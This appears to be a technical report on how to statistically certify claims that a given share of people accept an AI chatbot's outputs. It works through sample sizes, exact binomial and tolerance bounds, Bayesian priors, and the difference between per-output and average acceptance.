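# Statistical verification of claims that most people accept an AI system's outputs

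## What it means to say that 90 percent of people accept an output

Companies that build AI systems, and the auditors who examine them, sometimes want to claim that most people find a system's output acceptable. For example, *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for those models, and concluded that the people "largely agree" with it. Nobody can survey a whole population, so a company surveys a sample and infers what the rest think. Statisticians have good methods for that inference, but the methods only work on a claim with a definite meaning, and "largely agree" could mean 60 percent of people or 95.

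Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the state should give parents vouchers for private schools, and it answers with a paragraph in favour, a paragraph against and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The developer shows this reply to some people and then claims publicly that "at least 90 percent of adults in this country find it acceptable". The developer has to specify six things before anyone can check this claim.

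| What to fix | One possible choice for the voucher reply |
|---|---|
| The output | This exact text, shown after this exact question |
| The question put to raters | How far do you agree that this reply is acceptable? |
| The acceptance line | "Agree" and "strongly agree" count as acceptance |
| The target population | Everyone aged 18 or over who lives in the country |
| The threshold | 90 percent of that population |
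| The confidence level | 95 percent |

A rater is a person who judges outputs for the study. The acceptance line is the lowest answer on the scale that counts as acceptance. The target population is the people the claim is about, who may differ a good deal from the people the developer managed to reach. The output is the specific text that raters saw. A chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and the claim doesn't cover that new reply or an average over many replies.

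### Why not ask for everyone's acceptance?

Developers describe much of what they want from a chatbot in words that have no agreed boundary. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, collected public votes on rules for a chatbot and turned them into 75 principles for training one. The fifth is to choose the response that is "most fair and impartial". *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) instead considers tasks where a fixed test settles whether an answer passes, regardless of public opinion, and the rate of interest is how often a system's answers pass. No such test exists for "fair" or "respectful". An auditor can ask people whether an answer is fair or respectful, but people disagree about which answers qualify.

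An output that everybody accepts may not exist, even though requiring one would seem safest. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example in which a developer has two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. For the permissive version, the rates are 0.9 and 3 percent. Neither version meets both a safety team's limit of 0.5 percent on harmful replies and a customer's limit of 10 percent on refusals. The developer can meet both limits by sending each conversation to a version at random. If a fraction *c* of conversations goes to the cautious version, the rate of harmful replies is 0.9 − 0.8*c* percent and the rate of refusals is 3 + 12*c* percent. At *c* = 0.55, these rates are 0.46 and 9.6 percent.

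Now suppose a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3 percent, which requires *c* to be at least 0.75. The customer's limit requires *c* to be at most 7/12, or about 0.58. No mixture meets both requirements, and the developer still has to choose what to deploy, even if that means keeping the old version.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, had earlier shown how to find out whether a mixture acceptable to everyone exists when the parties will say only "accept" or "reject". Their basic method proposes a mixture and asks each party about it. When a party rejects it, the method works out that party's limit by trying mixtures between a version the party accepts and one it rejects, and then proposes a new mixture that respects every limit found so far. It ends with a mixture that everyone accepts or with a proof that there is none. Choo, Goldberg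 and Teh prove that any method that is always right needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to the number of parties, because anyone left unasked might object. A developer can question a dozen stakeholders but not every adult in a country, so even where a universally acceptable reply exists, nobody could verify that everyone accepts it.

Both difficulties ease when the claim is about a share of people rather than everyone. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) make this change for mixtures. When no mixture is acceptable to every party, they look for the one that the fewest parties reject, and they show that a random sample of the parties is enough to come close to it.

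### The question and the acceptance line

The two items in the table that look most like clerical details can change the result more than anything else. The best evidence comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated chatbot replies on 20 contested issues, including school vouchers. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair" on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers coded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

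The wording of the question mattered somewhat. When a reply presented both sides of an issue instead of taking the rater's own side, approval dropped by just under 10 percent on average, while agreement that the reply was fair dropped by 2 percent at most. A person can consider a reply fair without approving of it, though some people do neither. One participant objected to a two-sided reply about vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin".

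The acceptance line mattered far more. For the two-sided replies, 42 percent of cases had an average score of at least 0.75 across the seven statements that each participant rated. If acceptance means a score of at least 0.75, the acceptance rate is therefore 42 percent, but the same ratings give a rate of 96 percent if it means any score above 0.25. These figures pool replies on all 20 issues, so a particular reply could do better or worse. A developer that draws the line after looking at the ratings can get nearly any acceptance rate it wants, which is a good reason to make it commit to the line beforehand.

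Experts' acceptance rates also depend on what counts as accepting. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), one clinical reviewer accepted 74 of 120 AI outputs (62 percent), but 19 of those were "acceptable with minor revision". Without them, the count falls to 55 (46 percent). *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on investment banking work, has bankers rate how close a document is to something they would send to their boss, and counts a 4 or 5 as acceptable. A separate question covers whether they would work from the document or start from scratch. A draft could easily be worth working from and still be rated below 4.

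Engineers who write standards for indoor climate have faced this problem for decades. ASHRAE (2022), the American society for heating and air-conditioning engineers, defines a satisfactory indoor climate as one that more than 80 percent of occupants find satisfactory. Until December 2022 the definition used "acceptable" instead of "satisfactory", and in surveys of how people feel at that moment, a vote of 0 ("neutral") on a scale from −3 to +3 was enough. The revision raised the minimum to +1 ("slightly satisfied"). ASHRAE treats the two words as synonyms, but an office where everyone votes 0 no longer passes.

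### A share of people and a quantile of scores

Once the question, the line and the population are fixed, each output *x* has an acceptance share *p*(*x*), the fraction of the target population that would judge *x* acceptable. The developer's claim about the voucher reply is that *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.9.

The definition is close to one in research on telephone and video quality. In *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016) estimate a service's acceptability as the share of ratings at or above a threshold. They list it next to the mean score and the quantiles, and a small set of ratings is enough to show how these measures are connected. Suppose ten people rate two replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or higher counts as acceptance. Here are the ratings from lowest to highest.

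| | Ratings | Mean | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.8 | 9 of 10 |
| Reply B | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 8 of 10 |

The second-lowest rating determines whether at least nine of the ten people accept a reply. If it is 4 or more, so are the eight ratings above it, and at least nine people accept. If it is below 4, so is the lowest rating, and at least two people reject. Reply A passes this test and Reply B fails it.

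A quantile is a score identified by its place in the ordered list of scores. The same equivalence holds for a whole population, where the highest score that at least 90 percent of people give or exceed reaches the acceptance line exactly when the acceptance share is at least 0.9. A claim of the form *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.9 is therefore called a quantile claim. Conventions differ slightly in small samples. Hoßfeld and colleagues take the lowest of ten ratings as the 10 percent quantile, and applying their rule here would require all ten people to accept.

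Reply B has the higher mean but the lower acceptance share, because the high scores from eight delighted people outweigh the two lowest possible scores. A mean of 4.8 or more guarantees the quantile claim, and no lower mean does. If fewer than 90 percent of people give a 4 or a 5, the rest give 3 at best, so the mean is below 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8.

An average approval score differs from the share of people who approve. Stray and colleagues report average scores that rarely exceed 0.70 on either side of an issue. If acceptance means answering "agree" or higher, an average of 0.70 is compatible with any acceptance share from 40 percent (if those people agree strongly and everyone else is neutral) to 93 percent (if those people merely agree and everyone else disagrees strongly). The average alone therefore cannot show whether such a reply meets a 90 percent threshold.

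### Sample, confidence and false certification

The developer observes only the answers of a sample, the people who rated the reply, rather than *p*(*x*) itself, and the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the true acceptance share of the voucher reply is 85 percent, so the published sentence is false. The developer picks ten adults at random and decides to publish if nine or more accept. It then has about a 54 percent chance of publishing the false sentence. Approving a false claim in this way is called false certification.

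The confidence level describes how well a procedure guards against that mistake. When the true share is below the threshold, a procedure with a confidence level of 95 percent certifies the claim at most 5 times in 100 over the long run, however large or small the shortfall. The ten-person rule's confidence level is far below that. In "90 percent of adults, with 95 percent confidence", the first percentage is the claimed share of people who accept the output, while the second describes the procedure. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular claim is true, since the reply either has the claimed share of acceptance or doesn't. From here on, a certificate is a published claim together with its population, sampling method and confidence level.

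Teh and Goldberg prove for their problem that the number of people to ask, for a given accuracy, does not depend on the size of the population, so a developer with a million customers needs to ask no more of them than one with a thousand. The same is true when estimating a single acceptance share. But the developer must choose whom to ask at random. For three or more versions of a system, Teh and Goldberg also show that a method that uses no randomness and relies on the answers of only *K* people out of *n* may end up with *n* − *K* more rejections than necessary. In the worst case, a developer who always consults the same internal teams and large customers learns nothing about anybody else.

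### What acceptance leaves out

Accepting a reply is different from preferring it. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank several replies to the same prompt. A ranking shows which reply a person likes best, but that person may find all of the replies acceptable, or none. Raters in the American study preferred replies that took their own side, with average approval of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for two-sided replies. This difference does not show whether they would accept a two-sided reply.

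Correctness is harder to separate from acceptance, because some definitions treat agreement as a form of correctness. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they suggest a minimum threshold of support without specifying one. Agreement may be the only available test of correctness for questions of values, but it is risky for questions of fact, since nine people in ten can accept a wrong drug dose. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They expect people on each side to mark down misleading arguments from the other, which would push replies towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to later work.

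Harmlessness also needs its own check, because the people an output harms may not be among those who rate it. A reply with clear instructions for defrauding one's neighbours, for example, might please nearly every rater. ASHRAE's *Standard 55-2020* prohibits using the comfort standard to override safety or health requirements. An acceptance certificate should carry the same condition.

### Why 90 percent

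Statistical methods cannot determine what the threshold should be. If a bare majority were enough, a developer could call a reply acceptable even though almost half the population rejected it. If the threshold were 100 percent, one person's objection or careless click would be enough to fail the reply. Ninety percent is a round number between these extremes, but so is 80 percent, which ASHRAE uses for thermal comfort because it is difficult to satisfy everyone in a room. In a country of 50 million adults, up to five million could reject a reply even when the claim that 90 percent accept it is true. The percentage also does not distinguish mild dislike from outrage.

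Aviation regulators offer a more principled way to choose the percentage, based on how serious a failure would be. Under eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, a rule in the US federal code for large aircraft, a manufacturer must select design values that assure a material's strength with 99 percent probability and 95 percent confidence where the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity. Where other parts would safely take over the load, 90 percent probability is enough, with the same confidence. The corresponding eCFR rule for small aircraft gives no figure but requires probabilities that "account for the criticality of the structural element". By this reasoning, 90 percent may be enough for a reply about school vouchers, since a reader who dislikes it can look elsewhere, but it looks low for a letter that tells people whether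 they qualify for disaster relief.

A higher threshold also leaves fewer options that meet it. *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings* (de Dear and Brager, 2002) estimated the range of indoor temperatures that would satisfy a given share of occupants. The range was 7 °C wide for 80 percent acceptability and 5 °C wide for 90 percent, a reduction of almost a third. A chatbot developer who raises the threshold likewise rules out some possible replies, probably more on abortion, where the American raters did not readily agree on any reply, than on school vouchers.

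## Certifying one output from a sample of raters

The developer with the school voucher reply wants to certify, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 90 percent of adults in the country accept it. The simplest test is to pick adults at random, show each one the reply separately, and certify the claim only if they all accept the reply. The two percentages determine how many adults to ask.

### The zero-rejection rule

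Write *p* for the acceptance share of the reply. A random rater accepts it with probability *p*. If the raters are independent, so that one person's answer has no bearing on another's, two raters both accept with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* raters all accept with probability *p*ⁿ. The claim is false when *p* is below 0.9, and the chance that all *n* raters accept is then below 0.9ⁿ. To hold the risk of false certification to 5 percent, the developer needs

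0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 5.2 percent with 28 raters and 4.7 percent with 29, so 29 is the smallest number of raters that is enough when all of them accept.

Engineers use the same rule to test components. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives the general formula for a test in which no item may fail, *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *R* is the share to certify and *C* is the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, *n* is close to 3 divided by the share of rejections to rule out. This approximation gives 30 raters for a 90 percent claim (the exact number is 29) and 300 for a 99 percent claim (the exact number is 299). Both the formula and the approximation assume that raters are chosen at random.

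The formula also works in reverse. If *n* raters all accept, the highest acceptance share that the developer can certify is the *n*th root of 0.05. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, report that AI evaluations often collect only 3 to 5 annotations per item. Three unanimous raters certify an acceptance share of 37 percent, and five certify 55 percent. If one of the five rejects, the figure drops to 34 percent. These figures are low because a small panel can easily be unanimous by chance. A reply that 80 percent of people accept, well short of the 90 percent claimed, has a 51 percent chance of being accepted by all of three random raters. Panels of this size can't support a 90 percent claim about any one output, though they can still be useful for estimating an average over thousands of outputs.

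### Allowing some rejections

Under the zero-rejection rule, a single rejection sinks the certificate. A developer who asks more people can tolerate a few rejections. Suppose it is willing to accept one. If *p* is exactly 0.9, the chance of at most one rejection among *n* raters is

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

The first term is the chance that everybody accepts. The second is the chance that exactly one person rejects, and it has the factor *n* because that person could be any of the *n* raters. With 46 raters the terms are 0.8 and 4.0 percent, which add up to less than 5 percent. With 45 the sum is 5.2 percent, which is too high. To allow more rejections, the developer adds more terms. The term for exactly *j* rejections is 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, multiplied by the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*.

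| Most rejections that still pass | Raters needed | Share of raters who must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 100% |
| 1 | 46 | 97.8% |
| 2 | 61 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 76 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 89 | 95.5% |
| 5 | 103 | 95.1% |

The developer has to choose a row before it sees any answers. If it starts with 29 raters, gets one rejection and then extends the sample to 46, it gets two chances to pass, and the risk of false certification rises from under 5 percent to about 7 percent.

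A lower bound on the acceptance share can be calculated for any result, whether or not it meets a 90 percent threshold. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gives limits for a proportion that are correct in a stated percentage of repeated samples. Adapted to a one-sided claim, the lower limit is the acceptance share at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a chance of exactly 5 percent. For nine acceptances out of ten, it is 61 percent. The earlier ten-person rule certified a 90 percent claim on nine acceptances, which is about 30 points more than that result supports.

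This recipe gives 95 percent confidence because, whatever the true share is, the bound exceeds it only if the number of acceptances is so high that a count at least that high had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Counts that high occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the bound is too high less than 5 percent of the time. Machine learning researchers use the same calculation to bound a classifier's error rate from its mistakes on a test set. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) calls it binomial tail inversion and takes it from a 2005 tutorial by Langford.

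The default 95 percent interval in standard software is two-sided, with a 2.5 percent risk of error at each end. For 29 unanimous raters, its lower end is only 88 percent, and it takes 36 raters to reach 90. The developer is claiming only a lower bound, so the software should be set to compute a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5 percent risk at the lower end.

Statisticians disagree about whether exact bounds like this one are worth using. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that the error rate of an exact interval never exceeds the stated level, which is why some regulators require exact intervals, but that approximate intervals can be narrower. Critics object that exact intervals overstate the uncertainty and so waste data. For acceptance certificates, the exact bound seems clearly better. The usual approximation estimates the margin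 of error from the disagreement in the sample, so if all three raters accept an output, it gives an acceptance share of 100 percent with a margin of error of zero.

### Good outputs that fail

The calculations so far protect the public from false claims, but the developer worries that a good reply will fail. Suppose 95 percent of adults accept the voucher reply. The chance that 29 randomly chosen adults all accept it is 0.95²⁹, or about 23 percent, so the reply fails the test more than three times out of four.

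A test's power is the chance that it certifies a true claim, and the zero-rejection rule has very low power. ASTM warns that a product that only just meets the requirement will rarely pass a zero-failure plan, and that it must be much better than required to have a reasonable chance. In ASTM's example, a part required to last 1,000 hours on average has an even chance of passing only if its true average life is about 4,330 hours. The raters' test is about as demanding. With 29 raters, a reply has an even chance of passing if 97.6 percent of people accept it, so its rejection rate is about a quarter of what the claim permits.

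| Test | Chance of passing if 95% accept | Chance of passing if 98% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 29 raters, no rejections | 23% | 56% |
| 61 raters, up to 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 103 raters, up to 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 179 raters, up to 11 | 81% | over 99.9% |

All four tests keep the risk of false certification below 5 percent. The last is the smallest test with at least an 80 percent chance of passing a reply that 95 percent of people accept, and it needs six times as many raters as the first. Whether the extra raters are worth paying for depends on how many people accept the reply. If a pilot study suggests that about 98 percent do, 61 raters will usually be enough to certify it. If the true share is 91 percent, the claim is true, but the developer would need thousands of raters to have a good chance of showing it.

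Adding raters doesn't always improve a reply's chance of passing, because the number of rejections allowed has to be a whole number. Allowing one rejection requires 46 raters, so a developer who recruits 45 still needs every one of them to accept the reply. That is stricter than necessary, since 29 raters who all accept it would be enough. A reply with 95 percent acceptance has only a 10 percent chance of passing with 45 raters, less than half its chance with 29.

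A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a reply. If 28 of 29 raters accept it, the developer can't claim 90 percent acceptance, but the Clopper-Pearson bound still supports a claim of 84 percent. A developer who commits in advance to publishing the bound, whatever its value, can report a supported acceptance rate from every study.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 raters

Many machine learning papers use a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to bound how often a prediction rule is wrong. Applied to raters, it puts the acceptance share, with 95 percent confidence, no lower than the observed share minus

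√(ln 20 / 2*n*).

If every rater accepts, the developer needs this margin to be at most 0.1, which takes 150 raters. If all of 29 raters accept, the inequality gives a lower bound of 77 percent, while the exact calculation gives just over 90 percent.

The difference arises because Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the raters answer. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when opinion is evenly split, and falls to 0.09 at 90 percent acceptance and about 0.01 at 99 percent. The margin has to be wide enough for an even split, so it is far too wide for a reply that nearly everyone accepts.

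The problem gets worse as the threshold rises. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests of how rarely a system gives ridiculous answers, has the same problem with rates very close to zero. Hoeffding's bound tightens only with the square root of the number of samples, while the sharper Chernoff bound tightens almost in proportion to that number when the true rate is near 0 or 1. To certify 99 percent acceptance, a developer needs 299 unanimous raters under the exact rule and 14,979 under Hoeffding's.

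The Chernoff bound does better. When nobody rejects, it requires 29 raters, the same as the exact rule. With one rejection it requires 56, while the exact calculation requires 46. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound when each observation can only be 0 or 1, as with acceptance judgements. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for average scores on a five-step scale, where the binomial calculation doesn't apply. But a high average doesn't establish a quantile claim, as the example of Reply B showed.

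### Wilks's tolerance limits

In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks reached the same numbers while looking for limits that enclose most of a population, whatever the distribution of its values. Suppose 29 randomly chosen adults score the voucher reply from 0 to 100, and the lowest score is 62. Wilks's method lets the developer state, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 90 percent of adults would score the reply 62 or higher. That lowest score is called a lower tolerance limit.

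To see why it works, let *t* be the highest score that at least 90 percent of adults give or exceed. At most 90 percent of adults score strictly above *t*, so the chance that all 29 raters do is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. Otherwise, the lowest of the 29 scores is at most *t*, so at least 90 percent of adults give that score or a higher one.

All 29 scores reach the acceptance line exactly when the lowest one does, so the zero-rejection rule is Wilks's method with the line fixed in advance. The rest of the first table also applies, so the developer can use the second-lowest score as its floor with 46 raters, and the third-lowest with 61. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) has graphs of these combinations for samples of up to 500.

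The method is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Assuming that they follow a bell curve can lead to serious errors. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) simulated a skewed quantity that exceeded a limit 5 percent of the time. When they estimated that percentage from small samples by assuming a bell curve, the estimate was too low in about 70 percent of samples, and raising the sample size from 10 to 30 did not help. Ratings of a contested reply could easily be just as skewed, with a large group of satisfied people and a small group at the bottom of the scale.

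When the distribution is unknown, one should expect either wider limits or a larger sample, as *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* notes. The paper credits Robbins with proving that only ranked observations can provide distribution-free limits. Nuclear engineers commonly run a reactor simulation 59 times and take the highest result as an upper limit on the 95th percentile, with 95 percent confidence. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried this on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got 2.313, about 41 percent too high. This overestimate is another form of the zero-rejection rule's low power. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation, and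 an auditor of AI systems might value it for the same reasons.

Fixing the acceptance line in advance also avoids a problem that Blatman and colleagues faced. They measured radioactivity in 21 waste objects to estimate how many objects in the whole stock exceeded 100 units. They could not use Wilks's formula, because it gives limits only at values that occur in the sample, and the two highest were 156.67 and 79.67. Instead they used inequalities based on the mean and standard deviation, which gave upper bounds ranging from 23 to 45 percent for the share above 100. One of the 21 objects exceeded 100. If we treat this as one rejection among 21 raters, the Clopper-Pearson calculation gives an upper bound of 21 percent, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

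### Small populations

An AI system may serve a group small enough to list, such as the 100 employees of one firm. The developer then draws raters without replacement, so that nobody is asked twice, and needs fewer raters as a result. The claim that 90 percent accept the reply is still true if 10 of the 100 employees would reject it, and becomes false at 11. With 11 rejecters, the first rater accepts with probability 89/100. If every earlier rater has accepted, the second accepts with probability 88/99, the third with 87/98 and so on. The probability falls each time because each acceptance leaves one fewer accepter among those who remain. After 23 raters the product of these fractions is 4.7 percent, so a unanimous sample of 23 is enough for a firm of 100. The same calculation gives 19 for a group of 50 and 12 for a group of 20. The number of accepters in such a sample follows a hypergeometric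 distribution.

*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) applied this distribution to nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories, where a shrinking stockpile made small populations a practical concern. For a stockpile of 20, with 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, Darby requires 14 tests without a failure and rejects an older Sandia method that gives 11. Fourteen is correct for the claim that reliability is *above* 90 percent, because the tests must then rule out a stockpile with two defective weapons. Such a stockpile is exactly 90 percent reliable, so it satisfies a claim of "at least 90 percent", for which 11 tests are enough.

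Darby also points out that the certificate is weaker for people outside the sample. In the firm of 100, all 23 raters accepted, so the 10 rejecters that the claim permits could all be among the other 77 employees. For those 77, the certificate supports an acceptance share of only 87 percent. In a whole country, the difference is negligible.

### What 95 percent confidence means after a pass

Suppose the 29 adults have all accepted the voucher reply and the developer publishes its certificate. The 95 percent still describes the test, not the chance that this claim is true or the share of such certificates that are true. Imagine that 1,000 developers each test one reply on 29 new raters. In 900 cases the true acceptance share is 89 percent, just short of the claim, and in the other 100 it is 95 percent. About 31 of the 900 weaker replies pass, and so do about 23 of the 100 good ones. The test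 has stayed within its 5 percent error limit, since it certified only 3.4 percent of the false claims. Yet 31 of the 54 certificates, more than half, are false. How far to trust a certificate therefore depends partly on what share of the tested replies were good, which the test does not measure.

A pass also does not mean that a second test would give the same result. If 95 percent of people accept a reply and it passes once, it has the same 23 percent chance of passing again with 29 new raters. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* similarly criticizes the nuclear industry's 95 percent limits because repeating the analysis often gives a higher limit. This happens half the time if both samples are the same size and no values tie. An auditor who repeats a developer's study and gets one rejection has not shown that the developer cheated.

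The certificate is about the share of people who accept, and its guarantee is stricter than that of a forecast about the next person. Nine unanimous raters are enough for a forecast that only has to be right 90 percent of the time on average over many samples.

### Bayesian bounds

Calculating the probability that the claim is true requires a starting belief about the acceptance share, called a prior in Bayesian statistics, which the raters' answers update. If the developer starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the probability that the share is below 90 percent after *n* unanimous acceptances is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This probability falls below 5 percent at 28 raters, one fewer than the zero-rejection rule requires.

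That near-agreement is a coincidence that results from choosing the flat prior. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to shares near 0 and 100 percent. Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* gives the updated belief under this prior as a beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the number of acceptances plus one half and the number of rejections plus one half. With this prior, 18 unanimous raters are enough. The table adds an optimistic and a pessimistic prior, with the parameters of each beta distribution in brackets.

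| Prior | Probability of the claim before anyone is asked | Unanimous raters needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (19, 1) | 86% | 10 |
| Jeffreys (½, ½) | 20% | 18 |
| Flat (1, 1) | 10% | 28 |
| Pessimistic (1, 2) | 1% | 44 |

The optimistic prior has an average acceptance share of 95 percent. It might be reasonable for a developer whose last 50 replies on similar questions all did about that well in proper surveys, and ignoring that record would waste information. But the claim then depends mostly on the prior, since ten unanimous raters would support a claim of only 74 percent under the exact bound. The developer, who wants the certificate, also chooses the prior. An auditor should therefore ask for the evidence behind the prior as well as the raters' answers, and check whether the claim still holds under a less favourable prior.

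## Acceptance of each output versus acceptance on average

A certificate for the voucher reply covers only that text, but a chatbot writes millions of replies, so a developer would rather make a claim about the whole system, such as "90 percent of people accept our chatbot's replies". This claim has at least four possible meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

### Four claims about one table

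Acceptance can be represented by a table with a row for each of the *N* people in the target population and a column for each of the *M* outputs the claim covers. The cell for person *i* and output *x* holds *A*(*i*, *x*), which is 1 if the person would accept the output and 0 otherwise. The average of column *x* is the output's acceptance share, *p*(*x*), and the average of row *i* is *q*(*i*), the fraction of outputs that person *i* would accept.

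| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| The average acceptance rate is at least 90 percent | (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σₓ *A*(*i*, *x*) ≥ 0.9 |
| At least 95 percent of outputs each have an acceptance share of at least 90 percent (a two-level claim) | (number of *x* with *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.9) / *M* ≥ 0.95 |
| At least 90 percent of people each accept at least 90 percent of outputs | (number of *i* with *q*(*i*) ≥ 0.9) / *N* ≥ 0.9 |
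| Every output has an acceptance share of at least 90 percent | *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.9 for every *x* |

If every output passes, the two-level claim and the claim about the average are both true. But a sample of outputs can't prove that every output passes, since one that fails may lie outside the sample. The two-level claim allows a few outputs to fail, so a sample can support it. It also implies that average acceptance is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent.

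The claim that most people accept most outputs can be false even when enough people accept each output. Suppose "most" means at least 90 percent, and exactly 90 percent of people accept each output. If the rejections are spread evenly, everyone accepts 90 percent of the outputs and the claim is true. If a fifth of the people make all the rejections and each rejects half of the outputs, only 80 percent of people accept most outputs and the claim is false. A two-level certificate therefore doesn't show whether the same people reject each time.

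### Two systems with the same average

An even system, in which every output has an acceptance share of 90 percent, has an average share of 0.9. An uneven system, in which 80 percent of outputs have a share of 100 percent and the other 20 percent have a share of 50 percent, has the same average, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
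| Outputs with a share of at least 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Lowest acceptance share | 90% | 50% |
| People who accept at least 90% of outputs | Depends on who rejects | Depends on who rejects |

A chatbot resembles the uneven system if everyone accepts its replies about recipes and spelling but people are divided over its replies about politics. Its developer could truthfully advertise 90 percent acceptance even though one reply in five would be unacceptable to half the population.

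Real ratings are often uneven in this way. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in several AI benchmarks by how much human raters agreed on them. On every criterion studied, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus. The mix of items also affects conclusions about AI systems. When GPT-4-turbo judged summaries of computer code, it agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, both across all items and on high-consensus items, but the result could differ on contested items.

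### How little an average guarantees

Markov's inequality limits how many non-negative values, such as rejection rates, can be far above their average. If a system's average acceptance rate is 95 percent, its average rejection rate is 5 percent. If half or more of its outputs had rejection rates above 10 percent, those outputs alone would raise the average above 5 percent. So at least half of the outputs must have acceptance rates of 90 percent or more.

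An average acceptance rate of 95 percent guarantees only that at least half of the outputs are each accepted by at least 90 percent of people. For example, the average is 95 percent if 49.5 percent of outputs are each accepted by 89.9 percent of people and the rest are accepted by everyone. In general, the fraction of outputs guaranteed to meet the 90 percent threshold is 1 − (average rejection rate / 0.1).

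| Average acceptance rate | Outputs guaranteed to reach a 90% share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

The failures may also be severe. With an average acceptance rate of 95 percent, up to one output in ten could be unacceptable to half the population.

### What a few ratings per output reveal

Suppose a developer has a very large number of outputs and shows each one to a single, randomly chosen person. For both the even and the uneven system, 90 percent of the ratings are acceptances, in no particular pattern. Because one rating per output identifies only the average acceptance rate, ten million more ratings of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

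With two ratings per output, the systems come apart.

| | Both accept | One accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Uneven system | 85% | 10% | 5% |

Contested outputs produce more pairs of rejections, and uncontested ones produce more pairs of acceptances. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the same effect with coins. If someone flips each of many coins twice, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each turn up a quarter of the time, almost all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs.

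Two ratings per output still don't determine what fraction of outputs reach a given share. Suppose that in a third system, 16 of every 17 outputs have a share of 95 percent and the other has a share of 10 percent. Its row in the table would be 85, 10 and 5 percent, the same as the uneven system's. Yet 94 percent of its outputs reach a 90 percent share, compared with 80 percent of the uneven system's.

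If *K* random people rate an output with acceptance share *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them accept it is a constant times *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴷ⁻ᵏ. This is a polynomial in *p* of degree *K*, so how often each count occurs over many outputs depends only on the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᴷ. These averages are the first *K* moments of the distribution of *p*(*x*). The *k*th moment is the chance that *k* random people would all accept a random output. The developer therefore cannot distinguish two systems with the same first *K* moments from these ratings.

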